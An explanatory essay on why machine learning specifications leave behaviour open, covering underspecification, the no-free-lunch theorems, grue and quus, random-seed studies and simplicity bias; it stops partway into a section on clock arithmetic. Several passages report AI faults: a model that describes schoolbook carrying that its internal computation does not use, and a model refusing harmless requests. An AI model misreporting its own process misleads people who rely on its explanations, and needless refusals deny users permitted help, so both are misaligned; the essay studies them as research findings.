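# Unexpected outputs of machine learning systems on simple tasks, and why a specification does not settle behaviour

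## What is specified, what is trained, and when an output counts as unexpected

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These systems sometimes produce outputs that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw, on easy tasks as well as hard ones. One such system is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that the company Anthropic released in October 2025. When a user asks it "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that the sum is incorrect and then gives 13 as the correct answer.

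Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, documented this exchange and tested how far it depends on the wording. They gave the model another easy sum in about 60 phrasings, 20 times each. It answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" on every try and to "2+5=7?" on none. It also failed every time on "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never on "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The model can do the arithmetic, since its reply contains the right sum, and Murray and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to incidental patterns in the training data. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted a model that denies true sums, so the problem must have arisen somewhere between what the developers wanted and the finished program. Some terms are needed to describe where.

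### How a model is made

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or text in numerical form, and computes an output. In a neural network, the type of model behind most current systems, the computation runs through layers of simple units. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are usually random, so the outputs are useless.

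To improve them, developers need a training set, which in the simplest case pairs each input with the output they want, and a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly and small when it does well. Write θ for the parameters, f_θ for the model with those parameters, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) for the n training pairs. The usual loss is an average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

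Here ℓ measures how far the model's output for xᵢ lies from the label yᵢ. Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The algorithm moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

and does so again many thousands of times, as a rule with a small random batch of examples at each step. The step size η, the number of layers and the length of the run are hyperparameters, settings that people choose for themselves.

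A low training loss may mean only that the model has memorised the examples. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the model on those in a held-out test. These examples come from the training distribution, so they have the same kinds of input in the same proportions as the training examples. A good score is evidence of how the model will perform on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on different ones. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

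Reinforcement learning suits tasks where people can judge a result more easily than they can write down the right one. The model produces an output or a series of actions, and a reward function scores it. Reward is roughly a loss with the opposite sign, so the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Language models go through several such stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a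 smaller and more specific dataset, such as examples of good answers to users' questions. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, where rewards come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes only in outline how the model in the opening exchange was trained. The training data included public web material up to February 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Post-training then used feedback from humans and AI systems and aimed to produce a "helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". Anthropic had to turn those adjectives into examples and rewards before any training algorithm could use them.

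### Intention, specification, procedure and function

Suppose a company wants a program that takes a farmer's photograph and reports whether the animal in it is a sheep or a goat.

The intended behaviour is what the developers want the program to do, including in cases they never wrote down. They want it to identify the animal correctly in any photograph a farmer might take, including at dusk, in snow or through a muddy lens. They could state much of this if asked, but they have not decided some of it, such as what the program should output for a photograph of one sheep and one goat.

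The specification is whatever the developers supply to define what the program should do, here perhaps 10,000 labelled photographs and a loss that penalises wrong labels. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe how it differs from what the developers intend. Developers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but they can only specify a proxy, which is to misclassify as few images as possible in a given set. With sheep and goats, this proxy can fail in ordinary ways. The labels allow only two answers, and neither is right for the picture of both animals. Some breeds of sheep have hair instead of wool, and a hurried labeller will mark them as goats. If the photographer worked only in July, the specification includes no pictures of animals in snow.

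The training procedure turns the specification into a model. It includes the design of the network, its random starting weights, the step size, the order of the photographs, and when someone stops the run. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "specification" more broadly, to cover the training algorithm as well as the reward and the environment in which a system acts. The narrower sense, which leaves out the training algorithm, is more useful for tracing faults because two teams can use the same photographs and loss but different training procedures. Even with a faultless specification, the run may stop while the loss is well above the lowest attainable value. It may also settle on one of several models with equally low loss, for reasons that nobody chose.

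The learned function is what the finished model computes. It assigns an output to every grid of pixels of the right size, whether the grid shows a goat, a teapot or static. Even if the developers can list every setting of the training procedure, they know the function's outputs only for the inputs they have checked. A held-out test made up of July photographs doesn't show them what the model outputs for photographs from other months.

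Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that even on a very simple task, a training set can leave open which algorithm a network learns. They trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9+5 gives 2. With the training set held fixed, small changes in hyperparameters and starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms. Some networks used a method known from earlier research, which the researchers named Clock, that treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. Others used a less intuitive method, which they named Pizza, and some ran several methods in parallel. How deep the difference goes is open to argument, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the variety. Two networks that get every sum right also compute the same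 function, since a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, even if they use different methods to compute it. In clock arithmetic one can check every pair of numbers, but nobody can check every photograph, so two methods that agree on a whole test of photographs may well give different answers on one outside it.

Rudner and Toner's scheme has three levels: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer implements) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The scheme is useful for policy, but it does not separate the training procedure from its result. A run stopped too early and a run that fitted the photographs by an unwanted rule both count as mismatches between design and behaviour, although they need different remedies.

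For an assistant, the specification can include prose. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and the company uses the text in training. They expect the document to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in certain cases, so it does not fully capture the intention. They also call Anthropic's training methods "imperfect and imprecise", so a model may depart from the text even where the text is clear. The reply about 5+8 conflicts with any plausible intention, but one cannot tell from the reply alone whether the examples, the rewards or the course of training caused it.

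### Unexpected by whom, and when

Calling that reply unexpected also makes a claim about people. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and treats it as a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience. The paper concerns programs that "evolve", meaning that the computer copies candidate solutions with random changes and, in most engineering uses, keeps those that score best. A list of unambiguous instructions can surprise the person who wrote it because, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

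Whether an output is unexpected therefore depends on who is predicting it, what they know, and when. A developer who knows only that the sheep-and-goat program scored 98% on its held-out test will be surprised if it labels a sheep on a cliff as a goat. A colleague who had noticed that every goat in the training photographs stood on rock might have predicted the error. Unexpected is also different from unintended, since a fault that users have reported often enough becomes expected but is still unintended.

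The time matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias but ask for some leeway because experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. Such reports are reasonable evidence of what the experimenters felt, but they can't establish that a better-informed person would also have been surprised. That requires a forecast made before the result. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a platform that the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched to collect such forecasts for social science studies. Machine learning researchers can do the equivalent by writing down, before a training run, what the model will do on stated inputs, and then measuring how accurate their predictions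 were.

Some surprises are successes, unlike the mistake about 5+8. Lehman and colleagues have a category for cases in which evolution found better solutions than the experimenters had thought possible. In other cases the output is what everyone expected and only the method is surprising. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 correctly. The researchers examined the network's internal activity and found two paths working in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, the model instead describes carrying the 1, as taught in school.

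The same researchers set out to show that the model writes a line of verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. They found instead that it selected candidate rhymes before starting the line. When they suppressed the internal representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Anthropic adds that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so this account of how it rhymes is partial. Unlike a mistake, which anyone who knows the right answer can see in the output, a surprising method can go unnoticed as long as the answers are right. It may then give wrong answers on inputs that no test covered.

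### Why published cases are a poor guide to frequency

Surprising results are published because they are surprising, which can make them look more common than they are. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for a collection they call "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments from the same years that went as planned, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues also report a source of bias in the other direction, which is that researchers tend to treat such episodes as a nuisance, fix the bug and never write it up.

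The same difficulty is more acute in automated searches. Murray and colleagues built a program that generates prompts, has a second model score the replies for a particular fault, and then writes new prompts using the features of those that scored highest. The scoring model's instructions include a preference for surprising replies. At the usual settings, one search goes through tens of thousands of prompts and keeps 75. In a search for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 cases kept for Claude Haiku 4.5 were genuine faults. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the same model refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. These figures are compatible because the first is the share of real faults among cases selected for being faulty, while the second is the share of refusals in a fixed set of test requests. Neither is the rate in everyday use.

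The faults are still real, even though the searches selected for them. Murray and colleagues reworded the 45 best prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The unwanted behaviour generally recurred in tens of per cent of the replies, except for prompts from the search for needless mathematics, which had found little to begin with. The behaviour became much rarer when they placed Anthropic's published system prompt, the standing instructions for its chat product, before the user's message.

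Owain Evans, an alignment researcher whose experiments have produced some of the strangest published cases, told Qureshi (2026) that developers may train on datasets that look good to them and still get a model they did not want. He also regards the general usefulness of current chatbots as a success for existing methods. But if a billion people use a chatbot every month, he argues, seriously bad behaviour with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring still affects many of them.

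## Why training data that is fitted perfectly can leave behaviour open

A dataset can look good to its makers, contain no wrong labels, and still leave open what a model that fits it will do. In the smallest example, developers want a program that answers yes or no when given a picture of a red or blue square or circle. They train it on red squares, labelled "yes", and blue circles, labelled "no". Four rules fit these examples perfectly.

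| Answer "yes" if the figure is | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | no | yes | no |
| square | yes | no | no | yes |
| red or square, or both | yes | no | yes | yes |
| both red and square | yes | no | no | no |

Only four rules fit the training data. A rule here is a choice of answer for each of the four figures. The training data fix two of the answers, and there are 2 × 2 ways to choose the other two.

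The developers then run a held-out test. Like the training set, it contains only red squares and blue circles, so all four rules score 100%. A test a thousand times larger would give the same result. A single labelled red circle would rule out two of the rules, and a labelled blue square would then leave only one. But to add those examples, the developers have to notice that colour and shape always went together in their data. That is easy with two features, but with photographs of sheep and goats, they would have to notice that every goat stood on rock, as well as anything else that happened to appear with only one of the animals.

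The number of rules that fit the training data grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no rules. Each newly labelled input halves the number of rules that still fit. If the developers label 1,000 different inputs, 24 are left unlabelled, and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules fit every label. For any one of those 24 inputs, exactly half of these rules give "yes". In general, d features and n different labelled inputs leave 2 to the power (2^d − n) rules. Developers cannot keep labelling almost 98% of the inputs for long as features are added, because each new feature doubles the number of inputs. With twenty features there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a million labels leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules.

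### What follows if every rule is equally likely

Counting gives every fitting rule equal weight. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer did the same in the 1990s, in results about learning algorithms now called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible pairs of answers. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one case, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, the average error is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. This holds for every method of prediction, including one that always predicts the opposite of the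 pattern so far.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof for any finite number k of possible labels. Assume that all labellings of the inputs are equally likely. Then for an input x outside the training set and any label y,

P(x has label y | the training labels) = P(x has label y) = 1/k.

The training labels carry no information about x, so every algorithm gets an expected share (k − 1)/k of the unseen inputs wrong.

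The theorems depend almost entirely on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, each input's label might as well be set by a separate throw of a fair die, so a learner can infer nothing about the rest from the labels it has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the assumption has no good motivation and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In real problems, similar inputs often share a label. For example, a photograph of a sheep still shows a sheep if the photographer takes one step to the left. The theorems therefore do not show that all algorithms are equally good on real problems.

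A procedure that makes predictions from data alone must prefer some of the rules that fit the data to others. This preference is its inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses how well the procedure generalises as an inner product that measures how closely its bias matches the problems that actually occur.

Even a sensible bias can fail if the data are too narrow. Lattimore and Hutter favour a bias towards simple rules, and they illustrate its limits with the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If the algorithm receives labels for only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining string. Given labels for a random half of the strings, the same algorithm would very likely find the right rule.

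### Grue and quus

Philosophers discussed earlier forms of this problem. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman chose a time t and defined a predicate, "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green, and "to other things just in case they are blue". Every emerald found to be green before t is therefore also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses differ on emeralds not examined before t, which are green under the first and blue under the second. *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a web page that compares the wording in several editions, points out that no emerald has to change colour. In a world where all emeralds are grue, people just happen to examine the green ones first. Developers are in much the same position when their training examples come from one part of the world and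 the model's users live in another.

Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, asks the reader to suppose that she has so far added only numbers below 57. A sceptic asks why she is sure that by "+" she meant plus and not "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both functions, but 68 + 57 is 125 under plus and 5 under quus. It doesn't help to reply that she always followed the same rule, since the question is which rule that was. The choice of 57 doesn't matter. "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples," Kripke writes in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, and Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that there must be some number larger than any she has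 added.

Machine learning parallels Kripke's puzzle in its evidence, since a network trained only on sums of numbers below 57 would have zero loss whether it computed plus or quus. But Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact about a speaker could make it true that she meant plus. One reply is that her dispositions do, meaning the answers she would have given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists objections to this reply, among them that dispositions are finite and that people make systematic errors. A developer can ignore this dispute when checking what a network will output, because the finished network computes one definite function and anyone can enter 68 + 57 and look at the result. The puzzle has a closer counterpart in the developers' own intentions, since they may never have decided what the program should output for a photograph of one sheep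 and one goat.

Goodman's case also differs because nobody can examine tomorrow's emeralds today, whereas the developers in the first example can draw a red circle whenever they like. Goodman wanted to know what justifies preferring "green" to "grue", but a training procedure produces one of the fitting rules whether or not anyone can justify the choice. The practical difficulty is finding out which one.

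### Models that differ only in their random seed

The founding study of this difficulty in practical systems is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many models that perform equally well on a held-out test. These models can behave differently on inputs from outside the training distribution, so the procedure may return one that behaves badly there even though a good one was available.

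D'Amour and colleagues begin with an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the first weeks of data. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. Yet in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The value of D at which the fitting algorithm happened to start determined the forecast.

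The researchers could not write down the set of equally good neural networks, so they sampled it by training the same network on the same data several times, changing little except the random seed, the number from which a computer generates starting weights and other random choices. After confirming that the copies did about equally well on the held-out test, they gave them stress tests, inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour. If the data favour the wrong feature, every copy should have the same defect. If the copies differ, the data and the loss did not determine the behaviour.

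One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fifty copies of a common image classifier, trained with different seeds, were right on 75.9% of the held-out photographs on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The held-out scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated versions. All fifty copies lost roughly 56 points, and the differences between them were small compared with that loss, so the seed cannot explain most of it. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models and so underestimates its variety. That is a fair point, but a loss shared by every copy is still not evidence of underspecification.

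The results from medical imaging are more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain the variation in one of the two skin types where it was clearest (p = 0.29). The evidence for the other was moderate (p = 0.03), and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

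The language experiments used BERT, an earlier language model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on sentences about people in various occupations, where the grammar determines the answer but a model might rely on gender stereotypes instead, and measured how closely each model's preferences followed the real share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. A developer who chose among the models by test score would have picked the strength of the stereotype more or less at random. Models with weaker stereotypes were about as accurate as the others, so the task did not require the stronger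 ones.

### Differences that ordinary tests and retraining miss

Retraining with new seeds does not reveal the other rules that fit the data if every run learns the same one. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) built a dataset where this happens, similar to the coloured-shapes example but larger. Each image is a collage of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle. Every tile shows one of two classes (0 or 1, pullover or coat, and so on), and in training all four always agree with the label, so a model could use any of them. To see which tile a model uses, the researchers made four test sets, each with only one tile that still matches the label.

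Models trained in the ordinary way were about 99% accurate when the handwritten digit was the informative tile and about 50% accurate, which is chance, when any other tile was. In this case, agreement between runs would not be evidence that the training data determined which tile the models relied on.

To find the other rules, Teney and colleagues trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. For each image they computed every model's input gradient, a list of how strongly its output responds to a small change in each pixel. For models f₁ and f₂ the penalty is

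cos²(∇ₓf₁(x), ∇ₓf₂(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. With this penalty alone, the models could satisfy the condition by depending on different isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore kept them sensitive only to the kinds of variation found in realistic images. After further fine-tuning and a step that merged the best models, the researchers had models that reached 99.9%, 92.3%, 80.8% and 68.5% on the four test sets, almost exactly what direct training for each tile achieves.

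They also propose a formal measure, the degree of underspecification. It is based on the largest set of models that all fit the training and validation data but almost always disagree with one another outside the training distribution. The measure is the share of all possible models, by volume, that this set takes up. Taken literally, the condition that models almost always disagree is too strict for yes-or-no tasks, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input. The experiments require only that models use different features, which is a more useful condition.

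The same method worked on medical images. In one benchmark, models learn to tell tumours from normal tissue in images from several hospitals, then are tested on images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Standard training gave 68.4% accuracy on the test images. Teney and colleagues trained sets of twelve models, and the best in each set averaged 81.6%. They could not identify the best model from its accuracy on images from the training hospitals, so they had to use labelled images from elsewhere.

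More recently, Yang and Park (2026) repeated the seed experiment with networks of the kind used for chatbots. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, they trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join cities. In each fine-tuning question, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups.

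The models differed only in their pretraining seed, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. The median model correctly answered 89% of new questions like those used in fine-tuning, but accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss predicted this accuracy poorly. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that did best, about as many as a random choice would give. Most of the 278 models did badly on mixed questions, so here too the seed explains the exceptions better than it explains the usual failure.

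Yang and Park found related effects in Pythia, a family of public language models that researchers have pretrained with several random seeds. In the 160-million-parameter version, they trained a weak copy to imitate the internal representations of a strong one, which raised the weak copy's accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 25.6% to 40.3%. These models are much smaller than current assistants. Repeating the pretraining of a large model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so evidence about the largest systems is mostly indirect.

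### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that a specification does not settle behaviour can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A specification constrains what a system does in finitely many cases.
2. Many functions satisfy those constraints.
3. Some of these functions differ on inputs that matter in use.
4. Nothing in the specification selects among them.
5. Therefore the specification alone does not determine how the trained system behaves in use.

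A set of labelled examples covers only finitely many cases. A reward function can score any output, and a written instruction such as "add the two numbers" covers every sum, but a system still learns from only finitely many cases of either. Training applies the reward only to the outputs that the model produces during the run, and a written rule affects the model's weights only through a finite amount of training.

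Whether many functions fit the training data depends on the task. In clock arithmetic, developers can label every pair of numbers, so only one function fits. In most tasks they can't label every input, and many functions fit. Adding new kinds of input rules out some of these functions, but adding more examples of the same kind does not. For example, all four rules would still fit after a million extra red squares.

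The stage at which missing data are added can also matter. In another experiment, Yang and Park pretrained models without any statement that linked a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and the data hardly constrained how the maps fitted together. After fine-tuning on the angle task, all 30 runs stayed in the lowest of the researchers' four performance groups. Supplying the missing links after pretraining did not move any of 25 further runs out of that group.

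Developers can also shrink the set by limiting the rules a model can learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms need such a limit as a second input besides the data, and that learning theory justifies the algorithms relative to the chosen limit. Suppose the rule for ten features must add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules have this form, but all four rules for coloured shapes also have it, so the limit would not remove any of those four.

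Counting the remaining functions doesn't show that they differ where it matters, because the 24 unlabelled inputs might never occur in use. Showing that takes experiments, and the case is stronger for some applications than for others. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their fifty image classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The seed barely affected accuracy, which averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but any two copies gave different labels to about half of the photographs, compared with 16% on the standard test. The choice of copy therefore matters to someone who depends on the answer for one photograph, though not to someone who cares only about the overall error rate. Many failures on unfamiliar inputs also occur simply because nobody collected the relevant cases, which developers can often find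 by sampling what users send.

The premise that the specification does not select among the functions is true almost by definition, since they all satisfy it equally well. The more serious objection is that training never produces most of them. A training run is nothing like a random draw from 16,777,216 rules, and there is good evidence that separate runs can end up much alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to the next piece of text. The models agreed early in training, then grew apart. Larger ones became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares the internal organisation of four models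 trained with different seeds and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in its large-scale structure.

This objection is right about practice, and it makes the problem more manageable, because developers can reproduce, study and correct a fault that recurs in every run. But the specification still does not settle behaviour. The training procedure's inductive bias determines which rule the model learns, and that rule need not be the intended one. In the collages, ordinary training favoured the handwritten digit. A developer who wanted a vehicle classifier would have got the wrong model, and retraining it would not have revealed the problem.

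Something similar happens when the specification is a user's request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes tests in which language models wrote programs from task descriptions that left out necessary details. For 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and test conditions, ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. Such agreement therefore does not show that a request was clear.

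## What decides between rules that fit equally well

If separate training runs often arrive at the same rule although many rules fit the data, the training procedure must favour that rule. This tendency, called inductive bias, has several sources. One is the architecture, the way a network's units connect. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of two designs on clock arithmetic. A multilayer perceptron, the older and simpler design, has separate inputs for the first and second numbers in a sum. A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents the number 5 in nearly the same way in either position, so 5+9 and 9+5 start out similar and it has less to learn before it gives them the same answer.

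The starting weights and the order of the examples also matter, sometimes only in combination. Yang and Park paired the starting weights of each of ten city models with the data orders of the other nine. A model's original score on questions that mixed the two groups of cities did not predict the scores of new models that shared only its starting weights or only its data order.

Developers also choose an optimiser, the version of gradient descent that updates the weights, and they usually make many passes through the training set. Further passes can change the rule a network has learned, even after it has fitted every example. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from pretraining instead of a random draw, so what the model has already learned becomes part of the bias.

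### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Much of the bias may exist before training begins. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, point out that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function, and that some functions have far more settings than others. This is true even of the four rules for coloured shapes. If red and square are coded as +1 and blue and circle as −1, a model can answer "yes" when w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape + b is above zero. When w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random from the same bell curve, about 36% of the draws that fit the training data compute "red", 36% "square", 14% "red or square" and 14% "both".

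In general, let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. Suppose someone keeps drawing until the network fits a training set S. The probability of ending with a particular fitting function is then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. The denominator is the same for all of them. If f was a thousand times as likely as g before anyone looked at the data, and both fit, f is still a thousand times as likely afterwards.

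Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and it can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The curve that fits the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89.

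The common functions were all simple by a measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity. To apply it, the researchers wrote out a function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones. The measure roughly counts how many new patterns turn up as one reads the string from left to right, so 128 zeros score very low and 128 coin tosses score high. Their theoretical argument gives an upper limit,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

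where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each further unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. The formula does not prove that a given network has such a bias, only what form the bias takes if there is one, so the evidence for it comes from the sampling. The bias also has a cost. When the researchers trained the network on complicated target functions, it generalised badly.

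Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit, and gradient descent might add a strong bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, on two-class tasks using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar readings. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses random batches.) For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network until each made no training errors. They recorded the labels each copy gave to a fixed set of test examples and counted how often each complete set of labels occurred. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each set.

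The two frequencies matched closely. The random-weight probabilities of different fitting functions varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always produced one of the few very probable ones. The optimiser and the batch size each made a slight but measurable difference, though changing the step size could compensate for the effect of batch size. Mingard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias. Their estimates rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they note that other researchers found larger differences using a method that does not need this approximation.

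Later work has partly revised the random-weight account, which explains a good deal but not everything that training adds. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture?*, compared trained networks with randomly drawn ones that also fitted small training sets perfectly. Making the networks wider improved generalisation because of gradient descent. Making them deeper worsened it in both trained and random networks, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

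### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A bias towards simple functions helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets where a simpler rule also fits. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. Every image in one class showed a 0 and a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 and a truck. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary separating the classes by that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces. By this measure, the digits are much simpler than the photographs.

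Standard image classifiers learned the task almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, and when they shuffled the photographs instead, it hardly changed. The networks can learn to tell cars from trucks when nothing easier is available, but here they did not use the photographs. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, since they all relied on the digit. Teney and colleagues got the same result with their four-tile collages, which contain more features that a network could use.

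Shah's result is compatible with the work on random weights, which concerns functions that are simple, whether or not anyone wants them. A harder problem is that whether a rule is simple depends on the language used to describe it. The rule that answers "yes" when an odd number of seven inputs are on takes only a short phrase to state in English. Written as a list of the combinations that produce a "yes", it needs 64 entries, each naming all seven inputs, and none of them can be merged. The rule is also as complex as a rule can be by any measure based on how often a small change in the input changes the output, because flipping any single input flips the answer.

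A common response is to measure a rule's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can calculate this length, and it too depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages, but that amount can easily exceed the difference between two short rules. Goodman made a similar point about "grue", arguing that whether it is a basic term depends on the language.

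Valle Pérez and colleagues write that there is "nothing fundamental" about Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other measures they tried, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, also correlated with P(f) but ranked some functions differently. They leave open which measure best captures real-world regularities. Researchers can therefore use the claim that networks favour simple functions to make predictions only once they have chosen a measure and checked it against real networks, and it does not help to call whatever a network learned "simple" afterwards.

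### How a network learns clock arithmetic

Modular addition is one of the few tasks where researchers have followed the choice between rules in detail. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

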